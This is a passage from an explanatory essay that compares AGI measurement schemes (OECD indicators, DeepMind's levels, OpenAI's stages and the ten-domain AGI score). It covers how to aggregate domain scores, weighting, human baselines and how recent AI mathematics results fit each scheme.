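The terms s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores as percentages. The exponent p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula takes its limiting form, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

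Suppose a system were tested in only two domains and scored 90% in one and 10% in the other. Its ordinary average would be 50%, its geometric mean 30% and its harmonic mean 18%. A system that scored 50% in both would get 50% on all three.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%. A single zero reduces the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Without this substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero rather than 16%, but its final figure would only fall to about 22%. He also uses the uncorrected 58% profile, but the correction would lower his figure by less than a percentage point.

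Most of the drop from 58% to 24% is due to memory storage alone. Fourati imagines a model that scores 30% in that domain and matches GPT-5 in the rest. His formula gives it a coherence score of about 55%, compared with an ordinary average of 61%. The coherence score therefore falls sharply when a model fails completely in a domain, but fairly little when its domain scores range from 30% to 100%.

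Fourati supports his lower figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a hard benchmark of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the match depends on which benchmark is chosen. The same paper lists a science test on which the slightly newer GPT-5.1 scored 88%.

The dispute affects only scores below 100%. Each of the ten domains contributes at most 10 points, so a model needs full marks in all of them to reach 100% under either method. Below that, an ordinary average can make a model look closer to AGI than it is.

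### Are equal weights justified?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting is itself "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally". In people, reasoning is more closely tied to general intelligence than speed. A system that stores nothing cannot build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. Reynolds's illustrative weights, based partly on human test data, are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

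These weights do little to address the complaint about memory. Under them, a system with no memory storage would lose 7 points instead of 10, and GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 64%. That rise is small compared with the drop Fourati gets by using a different kind of average.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection. Reasoning tests predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but the same may not be true of AI, so they chose equal weights to "reflect agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Not knowing which abilities matter most is a fair reason to avoid weights based on human results, but it doesn't show that equal weights are correct.

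Reynolds also wants examiners to repeat tests after a delay and without the earlier context, to see whether an ability lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues build such delays into their tests of memory storage, but not into the other nine domains. Reynolds gives the hypothetical example of a model whose reasoning score falls from 70% to 30% in 24 hours, but it is hard to see why a model with fixed weights would reason worse a day later. Retesting would be more informative for anything the model had supposedly learned since its release.

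### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test that measures one thing in a person may measure something else in a machine. A test of whether someone can recognise letters and decode words includes counting the r's in "raspberry". GPT-4 did badly on that test partly because LLMs process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so its result is weak evidence of how well it understands a page. Image generation raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it is direct computation for an AI, whereas people imagine simple pictures and often need tools to express complicated ones, but they keep the test as a proxy for imagination.

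CHC theory may not transfer to machines. Its domains come from patterns in how people's scores vary together, and GPT-5's profile does not fit those patterns. A person who had never been able to store new memories could not have learned calculus. GPT-5 learned calculus in training and then stopped storing anything, so it gets full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. The theory's long record with people is therefore poor evidence that these ten domains are the right way to divide up machine intelligence. However, the definition only needs a checklist of what well-educated adults can do, and the domains can still serve as one.

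Hendrycks and colleagues address some of these worries. They treat reasoning puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning and adaptability, not as a strong proxy for overall intelligence. They advise examiners to rephrase questions or write new ones, because developers sometimes train models on the test questions or close copies. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performing when prompted is enough, an ambiguity that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies, so a model might get full marks without ever starting anything on its own initiative.

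### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody else seems to have published a full AGI score for a later model or repeated the original tests. Fourati reused the published scores. He also applied his formula to four other models, using 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, but its 67% is not comparable with GPT-5's 24% because none of those benchmarks tests long-term memory storage.

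The scores would be difficult to replicate exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but do not supply a complete dataset, so examiners have to use their judgement and may reach different scores. The 4 points for induction also depend on two sets of pattern puzzles that the authors keep private.

Newer models would probably score above GPT-5's 57%. One point is for adapting to hidden rules, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. GPT-5 missed that point, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would earn it. But most of the points GPT-5 lost were for memory, speed, vision and hearing, so a current model's total would depend mainly on how much it has improved in those areas.

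## What counts as human level in each scheme, and why do the verdicts differ?

The four schemes make different choices about whom to compare AI with, what to rate and how to combine the results.

| | OECD AI Capability Indicators | DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | OpenAI's stages | "A Definition of AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Average people on some scales, experts on others | Skilled adults, by percentile, from DeepMind Level 2 up | A person with a doctorate, an inventor, an organization | A well-educated adult |
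| Unit rated | The state of the art across all AI | One system | OpenAI's own systems | One model |
| Physical ability | Counts (two of nine scales) | Not required | Not specified | Does not count |
| Aggregation rule | For AGI, OECD level 5 on all nine scales | The threshold on most cognitive tasks | A sequence of stages | Sum of ten equal domains |
| Evidence | Benchmarks, examples and expert judgement | Approximate judgement, no benchmark | The company's judgement, no published tests | Specified tests, graded by hand |
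| Verdict | OECD levels 2 and 3 (November 2024) | DeepMind Level 1 (September 2023); still below Level 2 (2026) | Start of OpenAI Level 2 (September 2024) | GPT-5: 57% (October 2025) |

Level 5 means human equivalence in the OECD's scheme, performance better than every human in DeepMind's, and the ability to do the work of an organization in OpenAI's. A system that saw as well as an ordinary person would be at OECD level 5 for vision but closer to DeepMind Level 2, because it would only match the median person.

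### Which humans?

Verdicts on AI writing depend heavily on which people the AI is compared with. GPT-4 earned all 3 writing points in "A Definition of AGI", where a sample task is to write a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. Morris and colleagues also judged the LLMs of 2023 Competent at short essays. But the OECD put AI at level 3 on its creativity scale, where a good wedding speech is level 4 and an internationally bestselling autobiography is level 5. These judgements are compatible, because a model can write a clear paragraph and still be far from able to write a bestseller.

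The OECD argues that human abilities are a good yardstick because they change slowly, so a scale based on them stays informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

This is a good argument for comparing AI with people, but it works only if the human baseline stays the same. The OECD's scales switch between average and expert performance, and the OECD plans to make the baselines either consistent or deliberately different. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use AI. They suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. If skilled adults work with AI, their median performance rises as AI improves, so DeepMind Level 2 gets harder to reach every year.

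DeepMind's comparison with skilled adults is still the natural one for anyone deciding whether to give a job to a machine, because the alternative is usually someone like a translator or an accountant rather than a random member of the public.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a single well-educated adult as their standard because they wanted to measure human-level AI, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. No individual is a good lawyer, surgeon and composer at once. But their adult is still not typical, because a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in everything tested, which takes more than a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus and would lose points, so a model below 100% could still outscore many of them.

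OpenAI's stages compare AI with roles, which employers and investors care about. But a role combines many abilities and may need few of them at a high level. *The OECD AI exposure measure* handles this better by comparing AI with the requirements of each occupation. An AI system can be close to meeting the demands of an office job while it is far from OECD level 5 on most scales.

### How strengths and weaknesses combine

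The lowest of the nine ratings decides whether AI meets the OECD's benchmark for AGI. This rule is reasonable in one respect, because most human tasks need several abilities at once, and one missing ability can make the others useless. A care robot that converses well but can't lift people safely is unsuitable as a carer. But the rule is far too strict as a definition of intelligence, because it includes physical skill and a paralysed person would fail it. It makes more sense as a test of whether machines could do the whole range of human work, which is closer to the OECD's interest in jobs and education.

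Morris and colleagues defend their "most tasks" rule by pointing out that we call individual people generally intelligent even though their abilities are also uneven. An average, as in the AGI score, is useful because it rises with small gains that would not move a system up a level. A sequence of stages is the easiest to explain, but it works only if systems gain abilities in the expected order.

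A hypothetical system gets full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but cannot store new long-term memories. It can use whatever fits in its context window but forgets everything when the session ends.

Its AGI score is 90%. Fourati's alternative average, which penalises a complete failure more heavily, would give it about 38%.

The same gap does much more damage on the OECD scales, because so many of them include learning from experience:

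- On knowledge, learning and memory, the system stays at OECD level 3, since level 4 requires learning step by step through interaction with the world.
- On problem solving it also stays at level 3, since a level 4 system improves with experience.
- On language it could reach level 4, but level 5 requires lifelong learning.
- On vision, level 4 systems improve through feedback, so a strict examiner would stop at level 3.
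- On social interaction, even level 2 includes learning from one encounter for the next.

A weakness that removes a tenth of the AGI score therefore keeps the system below level 5 on at least five of the nine OECD scales, even leaving aside its lack of a body.

The OECD's ratings are less strict than its descriptions. It credited ChatGPT 4o with "strong social memory skills", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave the later GPT-5 zero for memory storage. The OECD may have been crediting recall within a conversation, while Hendrycks and colleagues tested recall after a delay. The OECD also lists limited social memory among AI's remaining problems, so its position is not entirely clear.

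On DeepMind's scale, the result depends on which tasks are tested. If most of them take an hour, the system could be Competent or better at nearly all of them. If most take several weeks, it would fail many because it can't remember its earlier work. Morris and colleagues leave open whether learning new skills is compulsory. If an examiner required it, the system could stay at Level 1 however well it did elsewhere.

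OpenAI's ladder does not test memory directly. The system would satisfy the problem-solving stage, and written notes might let it do several days of work for a user, which is how Bloomberg describes OpenAI Level 3. Notes might even be enough at OpenAI Level 5, which concerns AI doing the work of an organization, because real organizations use files to keep going when staff leave.

The schemes disagree about whether a good workaround counts. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure the underlying ability. DeepMind judges capabilities rather than processes, which suggests that notes should be acceptable if the work gets done. DeepMind's approach seems better for predicting how AI will affect an office, while Hendrycks and colleagues' is more useful for finding out what a model still lacks.

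### Rating the AI of late 2026

AI's actual profile is now nearly as odd as the hypothetical one. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in computer science and physics, along with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture states that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder.

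Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews, describes the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked by the proof software Lean the next day.

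The placements that follow apply each scheme's published criteria to this result. They are not official ratings.

The proof adds nothing to the AGI score because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. The reasoning points it missed were for finding patterns and adapting to hidden rules in puzzles, and a proof does not earn those either.

On the **OECD problem-solving** scale, the conjecture fits the description of a level 2 problem because mathematicians had already stated it in the technical language of their field. Current models plausibly reach level 3 on other evidence, since GPT-5 got full marks on word problems and on reasoning about other people's beliefs. A proof is little evidence that they reach level 4, where a system must interpret a complex social setting and work out for itself what needs solving.

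Level 3 of the OECD creativity scale requires work that is valuable, novel and surprising, and in 2024 the OECD thought LLMs typically fell short of it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, which is good evidence that they no longer do. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The published creativity rating would still not change, because the OECD had already given AI a 3 on the basis of AlphaZero.

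Level 5 for creativity is harder to claim because it requires a system that sets its own goals and produces new paradigms. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said of the May proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The model also didn't choose the topic, since OpenAI was testing it on a collection of problems. The new equation in the October proof might be a stronger example of invention, but it doesn't show whether the model can set its own goals.

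The OECD's knowledge, learning and memory scale gives scientific research as an example of a level 5 task, while level 4 requires learning from interaction. A model that proves important theorems but doesn't retain them afterwards seems to do part of level 5 without meeting level 4. The scale's order is based on the assumption that research needs human-like learning, and these proofs are evidence against that assumption, at least in mathematics.

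One could reply that research involves more than proving theorems. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the main idea of another OpenAI proof is buried deep in the paper and that the Lean version gives readers no understanding. This matters for the OECD's problem-solving scale because level 5 includes explaining professional knowledge accessibly. But Yuen's complaint is about one write-up, and writing a clearer one is probably easier than producing the proof was.

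Proving something no person had managed to prove supports a very high rating for research mathematics, perhaps Level 5 on DeepMind's scale. It barely affects the general rating, because mathematics is a small share of cognitive tasks. OpenAI says its May result came from a general-purpose model, so the two ratings differ because of the tasks they cover, not because one applies to a specialist program and the other to a general one.

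**OpenAI Level.** The proof strengthens the case for OpenAI's Level 4, Innovators. The Navier–Stokes result is even slight evidence for Level 5, since it took 10,000 agents. But Quanta Magazine reports that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and an organization also has to decide what to work on.

The evidence on AI's weaknesses is older than these proofs. It includes the OECD's ratings for robots, which date from November 2024, and the doubts about continual learning raised by Todd and by Hobbs and colleagues. It may understate what AI can do now, but its age is no reason to assume that AI has caught up.

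Progress in those areas would affect the schemes differently. A robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher in a cluttered kitchen would support OECD level 4 for manipulation but add nothing to the AGI score. Durable memory would add up to 10 points to the AGI score and remove an obstacle on several OECD scales, but it might not change a system's OpenAI Level.

### Which disagreements are real?

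Much of the apparent disagreement between the schemes comes from rating different generations of models. None of them placed GPT-4 and its contemporaries close to human level overall. GPT-4 scored 27%, the chatbots of 2023 were at DeepMind Level 1, OpenAI placed itself at OpenAI Level 1 in July 2024, and the OECD rated LLMs near 1 for problem solving.

The verdicts differ more for later models, partly because they cover different systems at different times. An OECD rating from 2024 does not contradict GPT-5's mathematics score from 2025, nor does the OECD's creativity rating for AlphaZero contradict a low rating for a chatbot. Some disputes are also about terminology. Hendrycks and colleagues use "AGI" for systems with the mental abilities of an educated adult, and "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Someone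 who uses "AGI" to mean Replacement AI may agree with them about every fact.

Some differences would remain even if everyone tested the same model on the same day. The schemes treat physical ability and missing abilities differently, and researchers disagree about whether tests designed for people work on machines. Hendrycks and colleagues base their whole score on such tests, whereas Morris and colleagues warn that many may not be valid for computers and need checking first.

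Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider "working memory" and "processing speed" not very insightful for AI. Without these two of the AGI score's ten domains, GPT-5 would have 50 points out of 80, or 62.5%, so the objection changes the total less than one might expect. It also seems more justified for speed than for working memory, which includes answering questions about a long film. It is useful to know whether a model can do that.

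### Could everyone use the same scales?

Direct comparisons of the schemes are brief. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss DeepMind's levels in one sentence, and the OECD discusses only the top level. Zhou and colleagues offer a more practical approach that puts tests and models on common scales.

"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" presents 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of a subject. The scales start at 0 and have no upper limit, although the current rubrics group all levels from 5 upwards together. An LLM applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. They then tested 15 LLMs and estimated each model's abilities from how its success rate changed as the demands increased.

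Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its surplus on the third scale does not help. An overall benchmark score does not show why a model fails. DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition, for example, does not show which questions it will get wrong.

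Zhou and colleagues' method predicted success on individual questions better than methods that did not explain their predictions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. It also showed that many benchmarks test things their designers did not intend, or lack questions across the full range of difficulty. A model's profile does not depend on which other models are in the study, so results from different years should be easier to compare.

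This would help the OECD in particular, and Patrick Kyllonen and José Hernández-Orallo have already worked on both projects. But the study covers only LLMs answering benchmark questions, which reveals little about robots or about what a model remembers a week later. Common scales also do not determine which humans to compare AI with. That would require testing people on the same questions, as Burnell and colleagues propose to do with a broad sample of adults, and then deciding whether matching the median is enough.
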